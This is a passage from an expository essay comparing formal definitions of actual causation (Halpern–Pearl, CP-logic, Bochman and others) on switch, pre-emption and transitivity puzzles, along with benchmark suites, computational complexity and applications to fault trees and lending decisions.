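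The two remedies seem to suit different problems. A mechanism variable or a conditional law is better for the poisoning example, because a chemist could determine whether any poison met the antidote without first deciding what caused Victim's survival or how people regard poisoning. No such fact separates the match from the oxygen or the professor from the assistant, because both members of each pair contributed to the outcome. In those cases people want to know which contribution was abnormal, and for that they need a norm. The ranch example fits neither case. If its two sets of rules reflect no difference in how anyone counts the votes, no fact about the mechanism can decide between them, and the answer depends on the modeller's choice.

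## Switches and threats that cancel themselves

A billiards expert hits ball A, which hits ball B, which knocks ball C into a pocket. *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, by Halpern, uses this example to show how naturally people conclude that the expert's shot sank ball C, assuming, as Lewis did, that causation is transitive. Hitchcock's boulder is a counterexample, because it made the hiker duck but did not save his life. Most later definitions do not treat causation as always transitive, but several still count events like the boulder's fall as causes of the final outcome when the model has enough variables.

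### The engineer

In a story by Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch as a train approaches, so the train takes the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. The flip put the train on the left-hand track, and travelling along that track brought it to its destination. Most people nevertheless deny that the flip caused the arrival.

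Let *S* be 1 if the engineer flips the switch and *Dest* be 1 if the train arrives. If these are the only internal variables, *Dest* is 1 whatever *S* is, and there is nothing between them to freeze. The flip is not a cause on the modified definition. Now give each track its own variable:

- *LT* = *S*
- *RT* = ¬*S*
- *Dest* = *LT* ∨ *RT*

In the story, the engineer flips the switch (*S* = 1) and the train takes the left-hand track (*LT* = 1), not the right-hand one (*RT* = 0). Under the modified definition, we can hold *RT* at 0 because the right-hand track was actually empty. If the engineer then leaves the switch alone, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. The flip is now a cause, and by Halpern's theorem it is also a cause under the two older definitions.

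A single variable for the train's route, with the values "left", "right" and "neither", restores the first answer. Freezing it at "left" guarantees the arrival, and leaving it free sends the train to the right. Halpern and Hitchcock object to separate track variables because they are logically related, since a train cannot be on both tracks. Beckers and Vennekens reply that this is a matter of physics, not logic. They also cite a story by Michael McDermott with the same equations, in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. They say the objection does not apply to this story, because a person can press a button with both hands.

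Halpern and Pearl defended the verdict that the flip is a cause. They argued in 2005 that a modeller who writes a separate equation for each track must have in mind that a track could fail, so it is not so odd to call the flip a cause. Beckers and Vennekens objected in 2012 that the story contains no broken track. If failure is a real possibility, they would give the law for the right-hand track a probability below 1, and the flip would then count as a cause in CP-logic too.

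Vennekens had conceded in 2011 that his definition could not handle the story, because the default value of the train's arrival changes partway through. It may change because an empty station needs no explanation until a train is on its way, after which the train's failure to arrive needs one. CP-logic makes every atom false by default throughout. The 2012 paper nonetheless writes the story as four laws: *switch*, *left* ← *switch*, *right* ← ¬*switch* and *destination* ← *left* ∨ *right*. The law for the right-hand track has become impossible by the time the train arrives, so the test keeps it. Without the flip the train goes right and arrives, so the flip is not a cause. This is the ordinary answer, but it does not solve the problem about defaults.

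Gelfond and colleagues want a model that would still work if the story changed slightly, for example if the switch had a third, neutral position in which the train never arrives. In their version, the switch starts at "left" and the engineer moves it to "right". The train gets from the fork to its destination if the switch is not in neutral, and there are two proofs that it is not. In one, the switch was out of neutral at the start and stayed so by inertia. In the other, the flip moved it to "right". Only the first proof is tight, because the second needs an extra causal mechanism. The first proof does not use the flip, so the train's approach is the only deliberate cause.

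This answer also depends on how the modeller writes the rules. If there were separate rules for arriving by the left-hand track and by the right-hand track, only the right-hand rule would apply, so every proof of the arrival would need the flip. The cause would then be the approach and the flip together, provided the engineer acted after the train began its approach, as in the story.

### Telling a switch from a backup

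The two-track example has the same values as the coffee story with a variable for Assassin's poison reaching Victim, and the same equations: *P* = *A*, *B* = ¬*A*, *D* = *P* ∨ *B*. A definition that uses only equations and values must therefore treat the engineer and Assassin alike, although most people would blame Assassin for the death and deny that the engineer caused the arrival.

Given these equations, both acts are causes under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, Hitchcock's active-route account, Bochman's definition and Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition. Neither act is a cause under Hall's reductions, Andreas and Günther's test or the CP-logic definition.

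In 2017 Beckers and Vennekens compared several ways of separating switches from early pre-emption. Brad Weslake allows an intermediate variable in switches but not in early pre-emption, so the two never share a model. Hall gives the backup in pre-emption a variable that can turn it off. Beckers and Vennekens object that every backup depends on some condition, and that even a railway track must be unbroken. A modeller could therefore turn any switch into a case of pre-emption by adding a variable for that condition.

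Their own proposal, which they also made for the coffee story, is that the act is a cause if the backup might have failed. In Hitchcock's story of the trainee assassin, the supervisor might have missed or lost her nerve, so the trainee's shot is a cause. If she could not possibly have failed, they accept that the shot is not a cause. To make this easier to believe, they put the trainee beside a railway switch. He sends the train left instead of right, and it kills a victim tied to the rails beyond the point where the tracks rejoin. They expect people to agree that flipping the switch did not cause the death.

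Probably they would, but the new story changes more than the reliability of the backup. A trainee who shoots supplies the bullet that kills, whereas one who flips a switch only redirects a train that was already coming. If *T* stands for the train's approach, the track equations become *LT* = *T* ∧ *S* and *RT* = *T* ∧ ¬*S*, and the death depends on *T* however the switch is set. The shooting has no counterpart to *T*, because the trainee's bullet and the supervisor's come from different guns. This seems to explain the difference better than doubts about whether the supervisor would have fired. It also fits the verdicts in W, which traces the arrival to the train's approach and the poisoning to Assassin.

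### A threat that cancels itself

Hall's second kind of case uses neuron diagrams, which translate into these equations:

- *E* = *A* ∧ ¬*F*
- *F* = *D* ∧ ¬*B*
- *B* = *C*
- *D* = *C*

*A* brings about *E* unless *F* stops it. *D* is a threat because it would set off *F*, but *B* blocks *D*. *C* produces both *D* and *B*. In the boulder story, *C* is the boulder coming loose, *D* is its flight towards the hiker's head, *B* is the hiker ducking, *F* is the blow, and *E* is the hiker's survival.

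Suppose *A* and *C* are both 1. Then *B* and *D* are 1, *F* is 0 and *E* is 1. If we set *C* to 0 and leave the rest to the equations, the threat and the block both disappear, *F* stays at 0 and *E* still happens, so *E* does not depend on *C*. But the modified definition allows us to hold *D* at its actual value of 1. Setting *C* to 0 then makes *B* 0, *F* 1 and *E* 0, so *C* is a cause of *E*. In the boulder story, this means supposing that the boulder never came loose, so the hiker has no reason to duck, but that it is still flying at the hiker.

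The verdict would be right if something other than *C* had produced the threat, because *D* would then be 1 with or without *C*, and *C* would have saved *E*. According to Vennekens, the mistake is to treat *D* as relevant to what *C* did while ignoring the link from *C* to *D*.

In CP-logic, *E* cannot occur until *F* has become impossible, and *F* becomes impossible only when *B* occurs. The law that produces *D* may fire before or after *E*. If it fires before *E*, the test keeps all four laws, and there is no threat without *C*. If it fires after *E*, the test discards that law, and again there is no threat. *E* therefore happens without *C* in both cases, so *C* is not a cause.

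Some people do not find the opposite verdict absurd. In Hitchcock's version, an assistant puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and Buddy then adds a poison that the antidote counters. Buddy would not have added the poison without the antidote. Beckers and Vennekens quote Hitchcock as reporting that "many people, but by no means all" deny that the antidote caused Victim's survival. Hitchcock's own active-route definition counts the antidote as a cause.

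### The inevitable shock

In a story that McDermott devised and Weslake and Bochman adapted, two people each control a switch, and a third is wired to an electrode. The third person gets a shock exactly when both switches are in the same position. The first person flips a switch, which forces the second to do the same. With *P* and *Q* for the two flips and *K* for the shock:

- *Q* = *P*
- *K* = (*P* ∧ *Q*) ∨ (¬*P* ∧ ¬*Q*)

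The shock comes whatever the first person does, because the second switch is always set to match the first. The shock depends on the second flip, since without that flip the switches would be in different positions. On the modified definition both flips are causes, because the second passes the but-for test and the first passes it if we hold *Q* at 1.

In *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, Bochman holds that only the first flip is a cause of the shock. The active rules are *P* ⇒ *Q* and *P*, *Q* ⇒ *K*. Applying Cut to them gives *P* ⇒ *K*, so any set of facts that yields the shock with *Q* already yields it without *Q*. Bochman considers this verdict more discriminating than the counterfactual one, and treats the second flip and the shock as joint effects of the first.

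CP-logic gives the reverse verdict, that only the second flip is a cause. The law for a shock with both switches unflipped had become impossible before the shock, so the test keeps it. That law would produce the shock without the first flip, but no law would produce it without the second. Under Beckers and Vennekens's 2017 definition, a fact is a cause if it contributed to the effect and its absence would not have. Only the second flip qualifies here too, because leaving the first switch alone would also have contributed to the shock.

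| Definition | Engineer's flip (separate tracks) | *C* in the self-cancelling threat | First flip, for the shock | Second flip, for the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | no | yes |
| Modified | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bochman | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CP-logic (2011) | no | no | no | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2017) | no | no | no | yes |

Bochman's verdict on the second flip is hard to accept because the rule *P* ⇒ *K* doesn't show what an intervention on the second switch would do. Zhang gave the same reason in the case of the professor who always copies a colleague. The first flip resembles the engineer's, since it only determines which of two arrangements delivers the shock.

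### When causation passes along a chain

Lewis held that causation is always transitive, so the engineer's flip and the dog bite are causes after all. A defender can add that calling them causes is true but pointless, which is why people don't do it. But the view also has implausible consequences outside the puzzles. In an example Halpern credits to Richard Scheines, a rise in the outside temperature raises a person's body temperature, which sets off the processes that bring it back to normal. On Lewis's view, the hot weather caused the person's temperature to be normal shortly afterwards.

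Beckers and Vennekens prove that transitivity is incompatible with the combination of two other principles: that but-for dependence is enough for causation, and asymmetry, which forbids an event and its absence from both causing the same outcome. The engineer story shows why. The train's taking the left-hand track depends on the flip, and the arrival depends on the train's taking that track, so by transitivity the flip causes the arrival. If the engineer had not flipped the switch, the same reasoning about the right-hand track would imply that not flipping it caused the arrival, which violates asymmetry.

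Hall at first gave up the principle about dependence, but later changed his mind. He had noticed that production is transitive and dependence is not, and suspected that the problem came from counting absences as causes. Halpern and Pearl answer that on their definition transitivity causes problems with or without absences. The engineer story supports them, because the flip, the train's passage along the left-hand track and its arrival are all events rather than absences.

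Those who reject transitivity still have to explain why it looks so plausible. Halpern thinks it usually holds, and gives conditions for chains of but-for causes. Suppose *X*₁ = *x*₁ is a but-for cause of *X*₂ = *x*₂, which is a but-for cause of *X*₃ = *x*₃. The first is a but-for cause of the last if and only if there are other values *x*₁′, *x*₂′ and *x*₃′ such that:

- setting *X*₁ to *x*₁′ makes *X*₂ equal to *x*₂′;
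- setting *X*₁ to *x*₁′ and *X*₂ to *x*₂′ makes *X*₃ equal to *x*₃′, which differs from *x*₃.

In the billiards example, all three alternative values are "does not move". If the expert does not shoot, ball A stays still, and if neither the expert nor ball A moves, ball B also stays still. But alternatives need not be defaults. For example, a student's A+ gets her into Cornell, so she moves to Ithaca. If she had gotten an A, she would have gone to a university in another city, so the grade caused the move.

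Halpern also gives two conditions that are easier to check and are together sufficient for transitivity, but not necessary. Each possible value of *X*₂ must result from some setting of *X*₁, and every causal path from *X*₁ to *X*₃ must run through *X*₂. In the engineer story, which condition fails depends on the model. If a single variable records the route, the first fails because no position of the switch gives that variable the value "neither". If each track has its own variable, the second fails because the left-hand track is not on every path. *Functional causality*, a definition for explaining the answers to database queries, is also not transitive in general, but *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) finds that it is transitive when the cause can reach the effect only through the intermediate node.

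One of Halpern's counterexamples to transitivity shows that a definition may block a causal chain in one model but not in another. Billy has a serious but not fatal disease, and two doses of the treatment would kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and that kept Billy alive. But Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since without it he would have had his single dose on Tuesday. Halpern says that none of the counterfactual definitions he considers makes it a cause of Billy's survival, which is right for his model. Now suppose we add a variable for Monday's dose being in Billy's body and hold it at its actual value. If Monday's doctor does nothing, Tuesday's doctor treats Billy, who then has two doses in his body and dies. The modified definition therefore makes Monday's treatment a cause of his survival,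 as in the self-cancelling threat, with the dose as *D*.

Halpern's conditions cover only but-for causes. In Beckers and Vennekens's version of McDermott's story, a second terrorist presses another detonator at the same moment as the first. The explosion no longer depends on the first terrorist's left hand, so there is no chain of dependences, but the dog bite is still not a cause. They therefore propose that, for causes of every kind, if *C* causes *D* and *D* causes *E*, then *C* causes *E* unless the absence of *C* would also have contributed to *E*. This condition excludes the bite, because without it the terrorist would have used his right hand. When there is a chain of but-for dependences, they hold that *C* causes *E* only if *E* depends on *C*, so the last row of the table agrees with the first.

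Beckers and Vennekens argue for the condition with two versions of a poisoning case. In both, Victim's coffee contains cyanide and Backup adds a liquid. In the first version, the liquid reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. In the second, it reacts with the cyanide to form arsenic, and lethal doses of both poisons remain. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, adding the liquid is a cause of death in the first version but not in the second, because removing the cyanide in the second also removes the arsenic. Beckers and Vennekens see nothing that could justify treating the two versions differently, and under their condition adding the liquid is a cause in both.

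The second version, however, has the same equations as Bochman's story of the potassium salts, with the liquid in place of the salts, the cyanide in place of the fire and the arsenic in place of the purple flame. Their condition therefore makes the salts a cause of the ignition, which is much less welcome because the salts only changed the flame's colour. The equations do not represent the difference between the two stories, which is that the liquid creates a second poison while the salts alter an existing fire.

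### Sartorio's Switch

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, who proposed the principle of asymmetry, also devised a switch example with two agents. A person is tied to the rails beyond the point where two tracks rejoin. Flipper sends the train to the left. The right-hand track was disconnected, but Reconnecter repairs it before the train would have reached the gap. The train goes left and kills the person.

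Sartorio argues that the death was caused by the disjunctive fact that at least one of Flipper and Reconnecter acted, and that neither act was itself a cause. If only Flipper had acted, the flip would have been a cause, because the other track led nowhere. If only Reconnecter had acted, the repair would have been a cause. When both act, each act prevents the other from being a cause. Halpern and Pearl had excluded disjunctive causes on the assumption that none remain once all the facts are known, but all the facts are known in this case and, if Sartorio is right, a disjunctive cause remains.

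In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther models the story with *F* for the flip, *R* for the repair and *D* = *F* ∨ *R* for the death. Each act is a cause under the 2005 definition, but only part of a cause under the modified definition, which counts the two acts together as the cause. Günther extends the formalism so that "*F* or *R*" can be the antecedent of a counterfactual. The counterfactual is true if the death follows from the flip alone, from the repair alone and from both together. He then changes the minimality condition so that a single act counts as too specific when the other would also have been enough. As a result, the disjunction is the cause, and neither act is a cause by itself.

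However, Günther's equation also describes the disjunctive forest fire, so his definition implies that neither the lightning nor the match caused that fire, only that one or the other occurred. Günther names two conditions for a disjunctive cause. Two events on different paths must each be able to produce the effect, and an event must switch between the paths. The equation represents only the first condition.

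Putting the tracks into the model supplies the second:

- *LT* = *F*
- *RT* = ¬*F* ∧ *R*
- *D* = *LT* ∨ *RT*

*RT* now means that the train gets through on the right. On the modified definition, holding *RT* at 0 makes the flip a cause, as in the engineer story, but the repair is not even part of a cause. On the 2017 definition, neither act is a cause, because the repair contributed nothing to the death and not flipping the switch would have contributed to it just as flipping did. Sartorio also concludes that neither act is a cause, but this verdict no longer carries over to the fire. The but-for test is enough to support her positive claim about the disjunction, since the captive would have lived if neither had acted.

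Her reason for clearing Flipper should also clear Assassin. If an available but unused route is enough to keep an act from being a cause, then so is the poison that Backup had ready but didn't need to use.

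## How definitions are tested and computed

In most of the arguments so far, someone tells a short story, reports what people would say caused the outcome, and rejects any definition that gives a different result. In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Glymour, Danks and colleagues argue that this method will not lead to a correct account of actual causation.

### The stone soup objection

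Glymour and colleagues, who devised the ranch vote, object that the standard stories are an infinitesimal fraction of the possible cases, and that larger cases raise new puzzles. They also see no reason to treat philosophers' judgements about such cases as authoritative.

If an outcome depends on *k* variables with two values each, there are 2^(2ᵏ) possible equations for it.

| Variables in the equation | Possible equations |
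|---|---|
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 |

The forest fire and the poisoned coffee use two of the sixteen equations in the first row, "and" and "or". The ranch vote uses one of the four billion in the last. Many of those four billion differ only in the names of the variables or in which value is called 1, but counting these as the same still leaves more than half a million. A model usually has several equations, so the number of models is larger.

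One can reply that nobody chose the stories at random. The bottle example became standard because it isolates one way the but-for test fails, and most of the four billion equations describe no mechanism anyone has encountered. This is a fair answer to the objection about the number of equations. It answers the ranch example less well, because the ranch's voting rule takes only three sentences to state and Halpern still had trouble with it.

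Another way to avoid the problem is to prove theorems, which cover every model at once. Halpern proved that each part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the older definitions, and this holds for all four billion equations. But the proof only compares the definitions with one another and cannot show that any of them is right. In 2025 Beckers tried to avoid the problem by deriving a definition from the purpose of causal claims, although he still required it to give defensible verdicts on the familiar stories.

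### A suite of 34 examples

A fixed set of examples makes it harder to pick only the convenient ones. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019) published such a set in *Causality & Control Flow*, with code to run it. They included every example from Halpern's 2015 paper and from a paper by Weslake, others from the literature, and three of their own. The set has 34 models but fewer distinct stories, because seven entries repeat a story already in the set with added variables for its course of events, and the polluted river example appears three times with different thresholds.

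They tested Halpern's modified definition, plain sufficiency, and their own definition on the set. Under plain sufficiency, a cause is a minimal set of actual facts that guarantees the effect whatever values the remaining variables take. Their own definition needs a model that marks some variables as *control flow*. Control flow in a program is the order in which the computer executes instructions, and in a story these variables record which events took place, such as a poison taking effect.

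The control-flow definition first sets to false every control-flow variable that was false in the actual story, which closes off the routes that events did not take, and then tests for sufficiency. It does not fix the events that did happen, because a cause may have been needed to bring them about. Plain sufficiency counts Billy's throw among the causes of the shattering, but the control-flow definition excludes it because his rock could break the bottle only at a second moment, when no rock broke it.

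The table shows some of the results, leaving out the effect itself and the control-flow variables.

| Story | Causes on the modified definition | Causes on the control-flow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive fire | each source | the two sources together |
| Disjunctive fire | the two sources together | each source |
| Needless antidote, plain equation | the antidote and the absence of poison together | each of the two |
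| Needless antidote, with control flow | the absence of poison | the absence of poison |
| Careful poisoner, with control flow | the antidote | none |
| Bach or Stravinsky | the note, and each person's choice | the two choices together |
| Railway switch, with control flow | the flip | the flip |

The first two rows are compatible because the definitions pick out different facts. The modified definition picks out facts whose change would have prevented the fire, and the other picks out facts that were enough to produce it. In a vote that passes 5–2, any two of the five supporters could have overturned the result by switching sides, and any four were enough to secure it. Künnemann and colleagues prove that one can compute all the sufficient sets from the necessary ones, and vice versa, as long as both definitions treat control flow the same way.

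In the antidote story, the extra variables change the result under both definitions, so neither counts the antidote as a cause of survival in the richer model. The example of the careful poisoner, who adds poison only after making sure that the antidote is in the cup, distinguishes the definitions better. Here too, the antidote both prompts the threat and neutralizes it, and the modified definition again counts it as a cause of survival.

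The concert example has the same fault. A couple have a note reminding them to go to a Bach concert, and they take the train together because they are going to the same concert. If the note had named Stravinsky, they would have taken the train together to that concert instead. But if we freeze one person's choice at Bach and change the note, the other goes to Stravinsky and they do not travel together. The modified definition therefore makes the wording of the note a cause of their train journey together. Künnemann and colleagues conclude that one should freeze only control-flow variables. They observe that nearly all the variables Halpern needed to freeze in his 2015 examples were ones he had added to describe a mechanism.

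Künnemann and colleagues report that their definition handles all 34 examples correctly, meaning that it agrees with the views of those who discussed them. That standard matters in the last row, where most people deny that the engineer's flip caused the train to arrive, but both definitions count it as a cause. Künnemann and colleagues allow for the train getting stuck, which is roughly how Halpern and Pearl defended the same verdict. A shared suite is a good way to catch a definition that breaks an old example while repairing a new one, but it cannot settle a dispute about the right answer to an example.

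### What people say when asked

Experiments could supply answers from people other than those who propose the definitions. The stone soup essay complained in 2010 that there was little psychological research of this kind. The best-known result, about the professor and the missing pens, favours Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering of worlds by normality over definitions that use only equations and values.

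Halpern and Hitchcock's method of grading causes fits judgments about overdetermination less well. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe reported two studies in 2017 in which either of two acts was enough for the outcome. People rated an act as *less* of a cause when it broke a norm, the opposite of the result in the pen case. On the updated definition, each act has the same best witness, a world in which neither occurs, so the method ranks the two acts equally and does not explain the lower rating. Icard and colleagues had predicted this lower rating from a measure of causal strength in which people sample alternatives according to how normal they are.

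In a 2013 study of groups whose members jointly succeed or fail, David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan varied how close each member came to making a difference, which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures, and how important each member's contribution had seemed beforehand. Both factors affected how much responsibility people assigned. The degree 1/(*k* + 1) therefore reflects only the first.

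The most relevant work on pre-emption is by David Mandel, who found in three experiments in 2003 that people give different answers when asked what caused an outcome and when asked how it could have been undone. They named as causes events that were sufficient to produce the outcome as it actually happened, but to undo it they chose changes that would have prevented any outcome of that kind. This favours definitions that follow the actual process over the plain but-for test, but it hardly helps to choose among those definitions, since they all agree about Suzy and Billy.

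These studies also collect graded ratings, while most of the definitions only sort facts into causes and non-causes. A rating of 3 out of 7 is not a "no", so the results bear more directly on graded accounts. Someone who agrees that the professor "caused the problem" may also be expressing blame.

### How hard it is to find a cause

The Halpern–Pearl definitions differ in how much computation they require, and their wording shows why. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also as hard as any problem in that class. For a single fact, the modified definition requires only one witness, which serves as the short proof. For a conjunction, it also requires that no smaller set has a witness. This puts the problem in the class DP, where a "yes" answer requires a "yes" to one NP question and a "no" to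 another.

The original definition is harder to test because AC2(b) has to hold for every subset of the variables on the path. Testing a cause therefore means finding a contingency that passes a test for every subset, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. The updated definition has the same structure but also allows causes with several conjuncts, so it needs the minimality check as well. This puts it in D₂ᵖ, which is related to Σ₂ᵖ as DP is to NP.

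| Definition | Models in general | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᵖ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has two values | NP-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Modified | DP-complete; NP-complete for a single fact | polynomial time |

The last column comes from *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026). A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of how component failures combine through "and" and "or" gates to make a system fail. It has no "not" gates, so a further failure can never repair the system. This makes minimality easy to check under the modified definition, because it is enough to put the members of a proposed cause back one at a time.

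These classes describe the hardest cases, and software can often solve other cases faster. In 2019, Amjad Ibrahim and colleagues translated the modified definition into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. A year later, Ibrahim and Alexander Pretschner recast the search for a smallest cause as an optimisation problem. Both methods need all the equations and work only with two-valued variables.

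Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, wanted to find every cause, not just a smallest one, and to allow variables with more than two values and equations that involve chance. Their basic algorithm builds up interventions one variable at a time, either changing the variable or freezing it at its actual value. At each step it keeps only the most promising interventions, up to a number the user chooses. The algorithm can use a simulator, or any other way to find out what an intervention would do, in place of the equations. The user also has to supply a rule for judging which interventions are promising, and Reyd and colleagues have no general method for devising one.

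A second algorithm uses the causal graph and works backwards from the effect. In the bottle story, it starts with the two variables in the equation for the shattering, *SH* and *BH*. The bottle survives only if both are 0. *BH* is already 0, so only *SH* has to change, and Suzy's hit is therefore a cause. The algorithm then keeps *BH* at 0, moves back to the variable that determines *SH*, and finds that her throw is a cause too. Nothing in the model comes before her throw, so the search ends without testing Billy's throw.

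Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version of this search finds all the causes under the modified definition and nothing else. They tried it on a model of attackers stealing a computer's master key. With ten attackers, the model has 113 variables, and the search took about 1.2 seconds on average. They acknowledge that this family of models suits the method, so they also generated 300 small random models with five to ten variables each.

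| Search | Models with exactly the right causes | Median evaluations of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, exact | 100% | 938 |
| Step by step, exact | 100% | 1,342 |
| Step by step, keeping 8 interventions, at most 5 steps | 63% | 200 |
| Backwards, with a spurious parent added to variables in the graph | 100% | 1,256 |
| Backwards, with up to one parent per variable missing from the graph | 40% | 256 |

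The last two rows matter most to anyone drawing the graph. An unnecessary arrow slows the search, but a missing one usually makes it miss causes. The step-by-step search took less computation than the backwards one when every cause was a single fact. For models that involve chance, a third algorithm concentrates repeated trials on interventions whose effect is still in doubt, which saved up to 37 per cent of the evaluations in the master-key model. Reyd and colleagues had no standard benchmark to compare with, because none exists for finding all the causes.

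Definitions based on logic programs start from a different input than the Halpern–Pearl definitions, so comparing the two directly is misleading. If the laws are deterministic and the branch is given, testing one candidate in CP-logic takes little more than deleting some laws and running the rest once. Testing is harder when the branch is unknown, because Vennekens's Prolog prototype has to search all the branches that fit the final state. Testing a candidate under Bochman's definition is in NP, because one can guess the set of supporting facts and check it by chaining through the active rules.

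LeBlanc's system and xclingo are more practical, but they perform related but different tasks. No one has put them or the Prolog program through a test like the one on the 300 random models, so we don't yet know whether the Halpern–Pearl or the logic-program methods scale better.

### What engineers and lenders need

Rosenberg and Glymour, in their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, describe the ultimate aim as a theory that people can agree to apply in technology, the law and everyday life. Fault trees are a good test of its use in technology. Engineers mostly use them before a failure to list the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of component failures that would bring the system down. Caltais and colleagues use them after a failure to find out why it happened.

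Their example is the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where an underwater camera lets the public alert a lock operator to waiting fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act:

*LockFails* = *Power* ∨ (*Public* ∧ *Operator*)

Suppose the power and the public fail but the operator does not. This case has the same structure as the prisoner example, and the public's failure corresponds to loading the gun that nobody fired. The original definition counts the public's failure as a cause if the model has only this equation, but not if the tree has a separate gate for "nobody raised the alert". An engineer could also draw an equivalent tree in which the lock fails when two conditions hold: the power or the public failed, and the power or the operator failed. The public's failure is then a cause again under the original definition, but not under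 the updated one.

For component failures, the modified definition gives the same answer for every equivalent tree. Caltais and colleagues prove that a cause is then a minimal set of actual failures without which the system would have worked. If all three components fail, there are two causes, the power and public failures together and the power and operator failures together. Their example instead gives the public and operator failures, which must be a slip, since the power failure alone keeps the lock shut. On the older definitions, each of the three failures is a cause by itself.

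A repair team can use the modified definition's answer directly, because it lists the sets of repairs that would have been enough. Caltais and colleagues defend the older definitions' sensitivity to how the tree is drawn. A gate can stand for a real subsystem that might fail for reasons missing from the diagram, and two trees with the same overall behaviour may contain different subsystems. That is a good reason to care about gates that correspond to equipment, but it does not justify a verdict that changes when someone only redraws the logic. Both older definitions may also count a component as a cause of the system's failure even if it can never affect the system.

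Definitions must also handle automated decisions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men, rejects men who fail the check, and rejects everyone else without one. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, since the bank would also have refused a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check and suppose that she was a man, the bank lends her the money. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes her credit a cause. The modified definition therefore correctly counts her gender, and not her credit, as a cause of the rejection.

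The definition is hard to apply to a real lender's model because its verdict is all or nothing, it was made for deterministic equations, and finding a witness can take a long search. The framework averages over many witnesses instead of searching for one. It repeatedly chooses which candidate causes to change, which variables to hold fixed and which alternative values to try. The score combines how far the outcome persists when the candidates keep their actual values with how far it changes when they take other values.

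In the tests, plain enumeration of witnesses took more than an hour with 17 variables, while the sampling method identified the right cause 85 per cent of the time with 89. The backwards search handled 113 variables, so the limit of 17 comes from enumeration rather than from the definition. But that search gives only yes-or-no answers, while the sampling method can compare how much each cause contributed. In a simulated epidemic, the sampling method assigned a lockdown about twice as much responsibility as mask-wearing, whereas the but-for test could not distinguish between them.

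Under suitable conditions on what is sampled, the score is positive exactly when the modified definition identifies a cause. Halpern's definition requires only one witness, however rare, but sampling may miss a rare witness, or averaging it with many uninformative ones may make its contribution negligible. The analyst also chooses the probabilities used to sample variables and alternative values, so two analysts with the same causal model can report different degrees of responsibility. The paper presents this partly as an advantage, because it allows an unlikely chain of events to count for less than an ordinary one.

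### One definition or several?

The repair team, the lender and the coroner have different needs, and a pluralist concludes that each should use a different definition. Caltais and colleagues come close to this view. They describe the three Halpern–Pearl definitions as a spectrum, from more emphasis on a system's structure to complete emphasis on which combinations of failures make the system fail. Beckers and Vennekens took a similar view of their four measures of Assassin's part in a death.

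Definitions can also use different kinds of counterfactual. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, consider a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if somebody had *forced* them to attend, or if we had *observed* them attending. The second question allows for the possibility that a student who attends is already more diligent. Structural models standardly use the first kind of counterfactual, in which attendance is forced.

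Park and colleagues represent the actual and imagined worlds by a joint probability distribution, which specifies how much the two have in common. At one extreme the worlds are independent, and at the other they match in every respect. Interventions can be added but are not required. The counterfactuals in Halpern and Pearl's definitions are therefore one choice among many. There need not be as many kinds of actual cause, because someone who asks whether the match started the fire does not usually want to know what we could have inferred about the weather from a match.

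The main objection to pluralism is that it can protect any definition from criticism. If the modified definition counts the wording of a note as a cause of a couple taking the train, a defender can always suggest that the definition is meant for some other question. Different purposes also don't explain every disagreement. The original definition counts loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause of the prisoner's death, which a coroner, an engineer and an insurer would all deny. A court also has to reach one verdict. If the gang's followers could choose the modified definition and the prosecutor could choose Beckers's, whether the followers' shots caused the death would depend on the choice of definition.

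Pluralism is more defensible if its supporters state the question before they look at the verdicts. For example, the question "Which repairs would have kept the lock working?" has a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's intuitions about causes, and the modified definition gives that answer.
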